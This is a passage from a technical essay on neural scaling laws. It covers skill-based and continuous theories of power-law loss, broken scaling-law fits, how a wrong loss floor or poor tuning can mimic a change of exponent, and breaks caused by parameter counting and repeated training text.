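*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives the same fraction for a related model. With α = 0.5, the tenth skill lowers the excess loss by 5% and the thousandth by 0.05%. With the Pythia models' exponent of 0.083, even the tenth skill would lower it by less than 1%.

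The steps also get closer together. A network's parameter count must grow by a fraction of about 1/n to add skill n, and its excess loss then falls by a fraction α/n. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a staircase whose steps all have the same average slope, α, but get steadily smaller. After a few hundred steps, it is indistinguishable from a straight line.

Suppose 0.1% of tokens take some skill to predict, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 0.5. The average loss over all tokens then falls by 0.001 × 2.5, or 0.0025 nats.

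Chinchilla's excess loss was about 0.16 nats under the refitted formula, so this step would reduce it by 1.6%. With a compute exponent of 0.18, a developer could get the same reduction by using about 9% more compute. Neighbouring models on a scaling graph often differ in compute by a factor of two or more, so the step would not be visible between two points.

### What would make a break visible

Learning a single skill would visibly lower the average loss if enough tokens needed it. If 5% of tokens needed the skill in the last example, instead of 0.1%, the average loss would fall by 0.125 nats, which is most of Chinchilla's excess. Individual skills also show up in the loss when there is very little to learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compute 16 output bits, each from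 three input bits. The network learned individual bits abruptly, at times that varied with the random seed, and the total loss dropped visibly when it did.

In the quantization model, though, networks learn the most common skills first. Visible steps should therefore appear among small networks, while the largest networks, where people most want to know whether something new has emerged, add skills too rare to produce a noticeable step. A large step there would require a common skill that takes so much capacity that only a very large network can learn it. The quantization model rules this out by assuming that every skill takes the same capacity, but real skills may well differ.

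A break would also be visible if a network gained many skills together. Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent, but suggest it might make more sense to think of some as depending on others. Suppose α = 0.5 and skills 1,001 to 2,000 all depend on one piece of knowledge. A network that had the first 1,000 skills and then acquired that piece would cut its excess loss by 29% in one step.

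Even this would not change the exponent permanently. If the remaining skills follow the same frequencies and require the same number of parameters, the curve eventually returns to its old line. For a lasting break, something has to keep changing as networks grow, or change once, permanently. The frequencies of the rarest skills might follow a different power law, for example, but that would be a property of the text.

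The other possibility is a change in the number of parameters each skill needs, which does depend on the network. If a reorganisation halved that number for every skill, the network would have room for twice as many skills. With α = 0.5, its excess loss would then be 29% lower at every later size, so the new line on a log-log plot would run parallel to the old one.

For the line to get steeper, the number of parameters per skill has to keep falling from one skill to the next, perhaps because the network builds new skills out of old ones. If skill k took a number of parameters proportional to k^(−0.2), for example, the number of skills would grow as N^(1/0.8), and the exponent for size would rise from 0.5 to 0.625. This is probably the closest the quantization model comes to the break that Krakauer and colleagues have in mind, because here the exponent depends on how the network organises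 its knowledge.

### Deriving sudden learning

Michaud and colleagues assume that networks learn skills suddenly, and Nam and colleagues derive this behavior from a model of the same toy task. In their model, the strength of skill k is the product of two parameters, a_k·b_k, loosely like two layers of a network. Training changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the other. While both are tiny, the skill's strength barely changes. As they grow, each speeds up the other, and the strength climbs along an S-shaped curve to its target. The time this takes is proportional to 1/p_k, where p_k is the skill's frequency, so the network learns common skills first.

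Adding up the losses on all the skills gives the same exponents as the quantization model, which are α for size and α/(α+1) for data and for training time. It also gives an exponent of α/(α+2) for compute if the developer balances size against training time.

To test the model, the researchers adjusted one constant to fit a real two-layer network as it learned one skill. They then used the model to predict when a network would learn each of five skills. The predicted starting times were about right, although the real network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill. In a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, the starting times also followed the predicted power law. However, the model leaves out a lot. It starts with a ready-made function for each skill, which a real network must discover, and it does not let skills interfere with one another.

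Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, allow for interference between tasks. They study a two-layer "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" network with many neurons, where the strength of the teacher's p-th neuron is proportional to p^(−β). Any student neuron can be drawn towards several teacher neurons at once. Ren and colleagues prove that the student nevertheless makes almost no progress on the p-th teacher neuron until a time proportional to p^β, then learns it abruptly. Once a student neuron has matched a teacher neuron, that part of the error vanishes and stops affecting the rest of the network, so the tasks become nearly independent even though the proof doesn't assume that they are.

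The loss from a missing teacher neuron is proportional to the square of its strength. After the student has learned the first p neurons, the remaining loss is therefore proportional to p^(1−2β) if β is above 1/2. Given the learning times, the loss then falls with training time t as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the student runs out of neurons. For β = 0.8, this is t^(−0.75). The proof assumes random inputs and a shallow network, which is very different from a language model. The smooth curve also requires many teacher neurons with widely spread strengths. If all the strengths were within a constant factor of each other, the learning times would be too close together to produce a power law.

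### The same curve without discrete skills

Other theories produce a power law without sudden learning. In the interview *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud contrasts his own model, in which a neural network is a collection of small algorithms, with the view that a network approximates a single complicated function. On that view, a bigger network approximates the function at a higher resolution everywhere.

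The second picture also leads to a power law. To halve the spacing between points on a line, you need twice as many points, but in a space of d dimensions you need 2^d times as many. If a network's N parameters work like N points, the spacing shrinks as N^(−1/d), and for a reasonably smooth function the error shrinks as some power of the spacing. The exponent then depends on the number of dimensions in the data. In this picture, a larger network gets slightly better at everything instead of gaining separate skills.

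*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to the amount of data. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the results. A linear student learns from a linear teacher by least squares, the ordinary method for fitting a straight line. The inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, and the variation falls off as a power law from one direction to the next. With unlimited model size, the student's test loss falls as a power law in the number of examples. Nothing in this set-up corresponds to a skill that the student suddenly acquires.

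Both kinds of theory rely on a long tail in the data. Nam and colleagues' derivation of the exponent for training time shows why the tail matters so much. It uses the fact that the loss on skill k depends only on p_k·T, the skill's frequency multiplied by the training time, but it doesn't require that loss to fall suddenly. If we replace the product a_k·b_k with a single parameter, the skill starts to improve as soon as training begins and approaches its target gradually. Its loss still depends only on p_k·T, so the total still falls with exponent α/(α+1). With α = 0.5, ten times as much training multiplies the excess loss by 0.46 whether the network learns each skill suddenly or gradually. Only the constant in front of the power law differs, and researchers estimate it from the data anyway.

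When Ren and colleagues tune the learning rate to the number of examples, their exponent also matches earlier results for linear models, even though their network learns in a different way.

*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law from barrier heights instead of skill frequencies. It treats learning as crossing a series of barriers, and assumes that high barriers are exponentially rarer than low ones. If the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, as it does in many physical systems, the two exponentials combine to give crossing times a power-law distribution. This avoids an awkward feature of the quantization model, which has to assume a power law in skill frequencies to derive one for the loss.

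*Renormalizable Spectral-Shell Dynamics as the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* (Zhang, 2025) models training without discrete skills but lets the network's internal features change. Zhang splits the error into components that shrink at different rates, groups those with similar rates, and tracks how error moves between the groups as the features change. If this movement is also assumed to have a power-law form, the loss follows a power law. So a network's internal features could change continuously without its loss departing from the power law.

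An unbroken curve is therefore about equally likely whether networks learn skills suddenly or gradually, so observing one gives little reason to favour either. The distinction between sudden and gradual learning is also less sharp than it looks. Michaud points out in the interview that a network's parameters always move smoothly, so one could measure how far a network is from having a finished algorithm and watch that distance shrink. By "discrete" he means that, judged by the loss, the algorithm is half-present for only a short part of training.

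### Whether learning one skill is reorganisation

Krakauer and colleagues could reply that learning one skill does not reorganise a network. If a network adds its 1,001st skill in the same way as its 1,000th, it is growing by more of the same, and they would expect an unbroken power law. On this view, the quantization model describes their baseline, so it isn't a counterexample.

The quantization model assumes that a larger network keeps the skills of a smaller one and adds to them, so it can't show what would happen to the loss if the whole network changed. Michaud and colleagues accept that scaling might instead completely change what networks learn, and they leave the question to future studies of networks' internals.

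But on this reply, the strict reading can apply only to changes that affect much of a network. A network might stop memorising sums one by one and develop a procedure for addition. A short description of that procedure would then predict the network's answers to sums it has never seen, so this part of the network would have reorganised in the sense that complexity scientists use. If sums are rare in the text, the loss curve would stay straight, so part of a network can reorganise without causing a break.

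Anyone who defends that narrower claim has to decide in advance how much of a network must change. Otherwise they could dismiss every reorganisation that leaves the curve straight as too small to count, and the claim would be true by definition. They also need a reason to think that a large enough change would alter the exponent. In the quantization model, even a reorganisation of the whole network would leave the exponent unchanged if it reduced the resources needed for every skill by the same factor.

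## How to tell a real break from a bend in the fit

Researchers estimate a scaling exponent by training models, measuring their losses and fitting a formula, so any claim that the exponent has changed is a claim about which formula fits best. A bend that looks like a break could also come from chance, from a wrong value for the irreducible loss, or from a formula that was only approximate to begin with.

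### A formula with breaks in it

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed a formula from astrophysics for curves that join several power laws smoothly. With E, A and α as before, it is

L(x) = E + A·x^(−α) · [1 + (x/d_1)^(1/f_1)]^(−c_1·f_1) · … · [1 + (x/d_n)^(1/f_n)]^(−c_n·f_n)

Here x is compute, model size, number of training examples or whatever else is growing. Without the square brackets, this is the ordinary scaling law. Each bracket adds one break, with three parameters:

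- d is the location, the value of x around which the exponent changes.
- c is the size of the change. The exponent is α before the first break and α + c_1 after it, so a positive c means that the loss starts to fall faster.
- f sets the sharpness. A small f gives a corner, and a large f spreads the change over a wide range of x.

When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1. When x is far above d, the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters and the bracket becomes (x/d)^(−c), which adds c to the exponent. A drop in level with no lasting change of exponent, as would happen if every skill suddenly took half as many parameters, needs two breaks with c_2 = −c_1. The curve steepens for a while and then returns to its old slope.

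Caballero and colleagues define "emergent" scaling as any curve with at least one break. Under this definition, a break is sufficient for emergence, and emergence is very common, since nearly every curve they plot has a break.

"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" tested its formula by fitting it and four simpler ones to small values of x and comparing their predictions for larger values. The broken law was the most accurate in 50 of 72 tests on image classification, where the runner-up won 10, and in 15 of 20 tests on language.

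For pretraining loss, though, the breaks helped little, and much less than adding a floor did. Only five of the language tests tracked a language model's loss as its training data grew, and the broken law did best in three. Its typical error across the five was 0.04% to 0.10%, compared with 0.03% to 0.17% for an ordinary power law with a floor. A power law without a floor had errors of 0.6% to 1.7%.

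With enough segments, the formula can also fit any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so a good fit with breaks doesn't show that the breaks are real. The formula has six parameters with one break and nine with two. In some tests they fitted it to results from seven sizes of GPT-3 and predicted an eighth, and a six-parameter formula is unlikely to fit seven points badly. They found that seven sizes were enough only where results varied little between seeds. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the largest few models in the fitting data and keeping whichever number of breaks best predicts their results.

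Sharp breaks are hard to predict even with plenty of data. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples and more than 1,000 seeds at each dataset size. The curve turned steeply downwards at about 415 examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fitting data included runs with at least 720 examples. In a simulation with no noise, they still needed points up to about 415. So a straight line up to some scale is little help in predicting whether a sharp break lies beyond that scale.

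### A doubling of the exponent at 10^22 FLOP

Suppose that a family of models has an exponent of 0.05 up to 10^22 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute) and 0.10 from there on. Beyond the break, the new excess loss divided by the excess loss on the old line is

(C/10^22)^(−0.10) / (C/10^22)^(−0.05) = (C/10^22)^(−0.05)

This is 0.89 at 10^23 FLOP and 0.79 at 10^24, so the excess loss is 11% and then 21% below the old line.

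Those percentages apply only to the excess loss, so the changes in total loss are much smaller. The table uses assumed values of 1.82 nats for the irreducible loss and 0.2 nats for the excess at the break, which are realistic for models of this size.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Excess on the old line (nats) | Excess after the break (nats) | Gap (nats) | Gap as a share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
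| 10^22 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^23 | 0.178 | 0.159 | 0.019 | 1.0% |
| 10^24 | 0.159 | 0.126 | 0.033 | 1.7% |

The old line would not reach an excess loss of 0.126 nats until 10^26 FLOP. With the break, the loss reaches that level at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute, but the measured loss there is less than 2% below what the old line predicts.

Chance variation between runs could hide some of this. Delphi is a family of 88 open language models that share one training recipe, with three seeds at each of two large scales, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. *Meta Models* (2026) used it to compare forecasting methods, and the best method's average error was 0.005 nats at 10^21 FLOP and 0.006 at 10^22. If that method gave one forecast for all three seeds at each scale, the seeds cannot have differed by more than 0.015 nats at 10^21 FLOP or 0.018 at 10^22, and they probably differed by less. A single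 run 0.019 nats below the line would be suggestive, and the average of several such runs would be convincing if the line were exact.

But the line is not exact. Videau and colleagues fitted the two-variable formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to a full grid of model sizes and data amounts, and its predictions for larger models were off by about 1.5%. When they fitted it to a sparser set of runs, the error rose to 4.3%. Their own formula, which raises the combined size and data terms to an extra power, reduced these errors to 0.5% and 0.9%. Choosing between two reasonable formulas can therefore create or remove a departure as large as the break in the table.

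### How a wrong floor bends a straight line

To see whether excess loss follows a straight line, a researcher first has to subtract the irreducible loss E. Suppose that the estimate of E is too high by δ. If the true excess is e, the researcher plots e − δ instead, and the exponent at that point appears to be

α·e / (e − δ)

As models grow, e shrinks towards δ and the apparent exponent rises, so the line bends downwards as if larger models had started to improve faster. If the estimate is too low, δ is negative and the apparent exponent falls, which looks like diminishing returns.

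The next table applies this to the refitted Chinchilla formula, with 20 training tokens per parameter. The error of 0.12 nats is the difference between the original and refitted estimates of E.

| Training compute (FLOP) | True excess (nats) | True exponent | Apparent exponent, floor 0.12 too low | Apparent exponent, floor 0.12 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
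| 10^22 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 10^24 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

A floor that is too high would make the exponent appear to quadruple between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, although nothing about the models has changed. A wrong floor curves the whole line, increasingly so towards the large models, whereas a break leaves a straight stretch on either side. The two shapes are hard to tell apart with only two or three models beyond the bend. A sensible check is to refit the law, letting the floor E vary, and see whether a small shift in E straightens the line.

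Leaving out the floor, as Kaplan and colleagues did, changes the exponent more than the break in the worked example does. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and reports values near 0.05 for almost every fit without a floor, and about 0.154 for the excess loss when the fit includes one. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law without a floor to the smaller Pythia models. The loss it predicted for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 nats too low, so anyone who trusted the fit would have concluded that progress had stalled.

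The largest models are the best guide to the irreducible loss because their losses are closest to it, but they are also the most expensive to train. Only 24 of the 245 runs recovered from the Chinchilla work used models with more than 4 billion parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimated the same law several times from independent samples of runs, using only models of between 4 million and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely, and the forecasts for large models varied with them.

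### What went wrong in the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla law is a useful case because Besiroglu and colleagues traced its errors to two sources, neither of which had anything to do with language models. One was that Hoffmann and colleagues, as they later confirmed, had averaged the fitting errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the algorithm searching for the best parameters stopped too early.

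The other was rounding. The paper printed the data exponent as 0.28, but the fitted value was 0.2849. For a training set of 10^11 tokens, this rounding raises the data term by about 13%, or about 0.04 nats with the original coefficients. That is larger than the gap that a doubled exponent produced at 10^24 FLOP in the worked example.

The original work also reported far too little uncertainty. Its confidence interval for the exponent for how model size should grow with compute ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

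The refit has its own limits. The losses read off the graph are accurate only to about 0.01 nats, and Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with unusually high ones. Their estimate of the irreducible loss has a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is again larger than the gap at 10^23 FLOP. (Errors in the floor and in the exponents partly cancel near the data, so predictions there are better than this number suggests.)

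Even so, the practical advice held up. The refitted formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reached the same advice after perturbing the analysis in various ways. A scaling law can be accurate enough to divide a budget between model size and data but too imprecise to reveal a change of exponent.

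A better search algorithm would remove only some of the looseness in the fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including those of Chinchilla, Llama 3 and Delphi. They ran the standard fitting procedure on each set, then looked for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. When they extended all these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The break in the worked example made a 100-fold difference in compute at 10^24 FLOP, so a forecast that far ahead might not distinguish it from an unbroken law.

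In these four cases, part of the spread came from poor optimisation. But in a synthetic example, two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm finds the highest and lowest predictions among all nearly optimal fits. A new model whose result falls between those two predictions is not evidence of a break, even if it is far from the best-fitting line.

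### How well forecasts of loss have held up

The looseness described so far is a worst case, and some forecasts have done much better. The fairest test of whether a law still holds is a forecast made before the result is known.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is the famous early example. OpenAI made the forecast without using partial results from the large run, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. However, it did not quantify the error, so outsiders can't say how small a break the forecast would have revealed.

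Delphi offers a more open test. According to Marin Community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team registered its forecast for the largest model in advance, using 300 times less compute than the final run. The final run used 10^23 FLOP to train a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, and its loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. The break in the worked example, a doubling of the exponent at 10^22 FLOP, would have moved the loss by about 1%, so such a break is unlikely in this family of models unless an error in the forecast happened to hide it.

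Other analyses of the same models are less reassuring. *Meta Models* gives the Delphi team's average error over seven held-out runs as 0.018 nats, about the size of the gap at 10^23 FLOP in the worked example. A plain Chinchilla fit to the same smaller models was off by 0.149 nats. Measured against that fit, the held-out runs would have seemed to depart greatly from the law, even though they were close to a better forecast. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the law relating compute to loss on worked solutions to school mathematics problems became inaccurate once enough of the larger Delphi models were left out of the fit.

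Scaling-law forecasts have also held up outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data and predicted the results of five later models, trained with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit, with an average error of 0.26% and a maximum of 0.66%. But the training data has to stay comparable. *InfoLaw* (2026) finds that the traditional law predicts too low a loss for larger models when developers repeat text and favour high-quality sources.

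None of these public tests reaches the scale of the largest commercial models. Delphi's 10^23 FLOP is less than a tenth of the 1.15 × 10^24 used to train OLMo 2 32B, which is itself an open model. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) did make predictions for OLMo 2 32B, using 0.45% of its compute, but they were about benchmark accuracy. Some were within three percentage points, and those for noisier benchmarks were worse. The public evidence therefore supports unbroken pretraining laws up to about 10^23 FLOP, and there is much less evidence above that.

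### Forecasts that include uncertainty

A single predicted loss does not show how far the actual loss must be from it to be surprising. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a network to output a range of possible continuations for a curve. They trained it on artificial scaling curves. Some fell smoothly, some had up to three breaks, and some fell, rose and fell again. The network learned to infer from the visible part of a curve how many breaks it contained and where it would go next.

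When a training curve was falling, Lee and colleagues never asked the network to predict a break that had not yet begun. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after such a break, so allowing for one would make the forecasts too vague to use. The network's range for a falling curve therefore covers what happens if nothing new occurs. It can't warn of a break, but it is a reasonable baseline for recognising one afterwards.

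Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, use a neural network instead of a formula. The network takes data from the first 20% of a training run, including the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens, and predicts the model's later accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though they gave that curve the true future loss. The network's 80% range contained the result 77.6% of the time, so its stated uncertainty was about right. Broken power laws had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of familiar models. But this work predicts test scores within a single run, so it can't establish whether pretraining loss breaks as models get larger.

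*Meta Models* got its best forecasts on Delphi by combining the two approaches. A general-purpose network for predicting from small tables learned to correct the errors of a Chinchilla fit, which reduced the average error to 0.009 nats. On the largest run, the error was still 0.032 nats, which is larger than the error that the break in the worked example would have caused at that scale.

### Testing for a break

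A convincing test for a break would combine the following steps.

1. Fix the baseline before training the large models. The researchers should record the formula, the fitting procedure, the range of losses they would count as normal, and the direction and rough location of the break they expect. The range should cover all the nearly optimal fits, as Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend.

2. Tune every scale equally well, because poor tuning at some sizes can produce a false break. Equal tuning doesn't mean an equal number of attempts. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Their small models revealed no scaling law with 4 settings per scale, and gave an accurate one only with 256.

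3. Train several seeds at each scale and report them individually, since an average can hide two separate clusters of results. More seeds reduce only the effect of chance. If the baseline itself is typically off by 0.018 nats, a gap of 0.019 is unremarkable however many seeds went into it.

4. Penalise the extra parameters. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, requires one break with its three parameters to make the data about 90 times as likely when there are 20 models, and 1,000 times as likely when there are 100. Standard significance tables are unreliable here, because the location and sharpness of a break mean nothing if there is no break. A safer method is to simulate many sets of losses from the unbroken law, fit both formulas to each set, and count how often chance alone gives the broken one as large an advantage.

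5. Hold out several larger models, spaced well apart. One low loss could be a lucky run or a poor forecast. After a real change of exponent the gap should keep growing, from 11% of the excess to 21% in the worked example. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) likewise recommends looking for trends in the differences between forecast and result, which can reveal a changing slope or floor. The uncertainty of the forecast grows with distance too, so the gap has to grow faster than the uncertainty does.

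6. Repeat the whole test on different training data. A mistake in one team's fit should not recur at the same scale in someone else's models. If the break does recur but at a different scale, the researchers should find out whether its position follows some property of the data, such as how much text was available.

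## Breaks with causes other than reorganisation

A break is not sufficient for emergence, because even a well-measured scaling curve can bend without a reorganisation inside the networks. Researchers have traced several bends to their causes, which include a decision about which parameters to count and a shortage of fresh text.

### Which parameters to count

Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 both found that the best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grows as a power of compute, C^s, but the 2020 estimate of s was 0.73 and the 2022 estimate was 0.50. With ten times the compute, an s of 0.73 means training a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text, while 0.50 means increasing both by a factor of 3.2. The 2020 estimate influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. It came from smaller models than the 2022 estimate, so a reader could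 have concluded that the exponent changes as models grow.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, derived just such a change from the Chinchilla law itself. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In a network whose depth grows in proportion to its width, this table grows with the width, and the rest of the network grows with the width cubed. If N is the number of parameters outside the table, the total is therefore

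N + ω·N^(1/3)

where ω is about 47,500 for the Chinchilla family. The table accounts for most of a tiny model and almost none of a huge one. The two parts are equal when N is about 10 million.

Pearce and Song put this total into the Chinchilla formula and recalculated the best model size, leaving the embeddings out of both size and compute. The result is not a power law. With the refitted constants, s is about 0.76 for the smallest models, rises as the table's share shrinks, and then settles at 0.51. When they simulated models in the range Kaplan and colleagues used and fitted one power law to them, they got 0.78, or 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants.

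They then trained five tiny models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all the parameters gave an s of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Both numbers come from the same trained models, so nothing inside the models can explain the difference.

A similar correction explains most of the gap between Kaplan and colleagues' loss exponent of 0.057 and the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178. Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla losses for small models, left out the embeddings, fitted a power law with no floor, and got an exponent of 0.069.

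This break poses a problem for Krakauer and colleagues' condition that the scale of a break must not be "set externally". The size at which s changes depends on the vocabulary and the proportions of the network. Someone could reasonably call that size an internal scale, but the break disappears when the researcher counts every parameter.

### Warm-up and tuning

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) studied the same disagreement experimentally in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using more than 900 training runs and models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started with a set-up close to the 2020 one and corrected one thing at a time. The table gives their estimates of s on two collections of web text. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay.

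| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute used by the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for each token. Leaving this layer out of the count understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

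Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the adjustments to the parameters start small and grow. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.57 billion tokens for every model. The best amount of training text for a small model was about that much or less, so small models had to train on more text than they should have needed just to finish the warm-up. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model a warm-up of one token per parameter.

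The last correction concerns the *batch*, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. With a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, the smallest models received a few hundred adjustments, which was probably too few.

Hoffmann and colleagues had offered a different explanation, that the earlier work had not matched the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues tested this and found that matching the decay changed s by only about 0.03. The set-up that came closest to 0.50 had no decay.

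They started from an s of about 0.86 because Kaplan and colleagues had originally measured 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues then adjusted for batch size, which gave 0.73. From the starting point of 0.86, counting the last layer accounts for between 38% and 48% of the total change. Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem, and they tried to explain only the adjusted figure of 0.73. Both groups found that counting was the largest single cause.

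Poor tuning also bends the loss curve, because it harms small models most. At the lowest compute budgets, shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each reduced the loss by up to 0.5 nats. At the highest budgets, neither made much difference. Suppose a small, well-tuned model has an excess loss of 2.0 nats and the true exponent is 0.18, so ten times the compute reduces the excess to 1.32 nats. If poor tuning adds 0.5 nats to the smaller model's loss and nothing to the larger one's, the exponent between them appears to be 0.28. At higher compute, the measured exponent returns to 0.18, and a researcher might report that scaling had slowed down.

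Two mistakes can also cancel each other. The loss curve from the uncorrected set-up almost coincided with the fully corrected one, because poor tuning made the loss too high while the missing layer made the compute estimate too low. Porian and colleagues could still distinguish tuned from untuned curves by extrapolation, since only the tuned losses followed a power law with a floor that predicted accurately beyond the fitted data. They confirmed this with a single run at about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly three times the largest budget in the fit.

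Lourie and colleagues isolated the effect of tuning by varying only how many settings they tried for each model size in the fit. They judged each resulting law against the same well-tuned models, which had up to 268 million parameters. Trying 4 settings revealed no law, 16 were still too few, 64 gave a visible but imprecise law, and 256 gave an accurate one.

Their theory of tuning explains why the small models end up less well tuned. After M random trials, the gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of settings that effectively matter near the optimum. Running 16 times as many trials reduces the gap by a factor of 4 if γ is 4, and by a factor of 256 if γ is 1. Lourie and colleagues found that γ falls towards 1 as models grow, so the same number of trials at every size leaves the small models further from their best possible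 loss.

Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable law. This may be compatible with Pearce and Song's result, though it seems to contradict it, because Lourie and colleagues asked whether a formula for loss fits well, whereas Pearce and Song asked what exponent it gives. A formula could fit well under several ways of counting and still give a different exponent for each.

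### Repeated text

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how this repetition affects loss. They held compute and model size fixed and varied the amount of unique text, so any difference in loss had to come from repetition. Four passes over the same text barely raised the loss. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

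With more passes, each repetition adds less. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, their formula replaces the number of tokens in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. For small R, a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. However large R becomes, D′ never exceeds 16 times U.

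This bends the loss curve. The next table shows the effective data after a given number of passes. It also shows the exponent a researcher would measure for the data term at that point if they counted every repeated token as new and the true exponent were 0.37.

| Passes over the text | Effective data, in multiples of U | Apparent data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.21 |
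| 40 | 14.9 | 0.07 |

The real damage can be worse than this formula predicts, because its predicted loss never rises. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the loss of 300-million-parameter models rises after enough passes. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, but they removed most of the affected runs before fitting their formula. They expected that suitable regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text, could prevent the rise.

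Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the rise separately. They fitted the Chinchilla law to runs with a single pass, used it to predict runs with up to 16 passes as if all the text were new, and examined how far the actual losses lay above the predictions. The gap grew faster than in proportion to the number of repetitions, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. The simplest of their formulas adds one term to the Chinchilla law:

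L = E + A/N^a + B/(U·(1 + R))^b + P·R·N/U

Repetition reduces the third term and increases the last one. For a model of a given size, setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives the number of passes at which the loss is lowest:

1 + R = [b·B·U^(1−b) / (P·N)]^(1/(1+b))

With b near 0.37, doubling the model size reduces this number by about 40%, and doubling the unique text raises it by about 38%.

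A developer can move this bend by changing a single training setting, such as *weight decay*, a form of regularisation that continually shrinks the parameters towards zero. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay to ten times its standard strength and held the other settings constant, P fell by about 70%. According to the formula above, the lowest loss would then come after about 2.4 times as many passes.

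Lovelace and colleagues also checked their most detailed formula by using it to plan new runs. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the best plan under their formula was a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes, which reached a loss of 2.88 nats. The best plan under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues was a smaller model trained for seven passes, which reached 2.96. A plan that treated repeated text as new used ten passes and reached 3.02.

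The "set externally" condition excludes most breaks of this kind, but an investigator can apply it only if they know how often the text was repeated, and developers don't always publish that.

### Selected data

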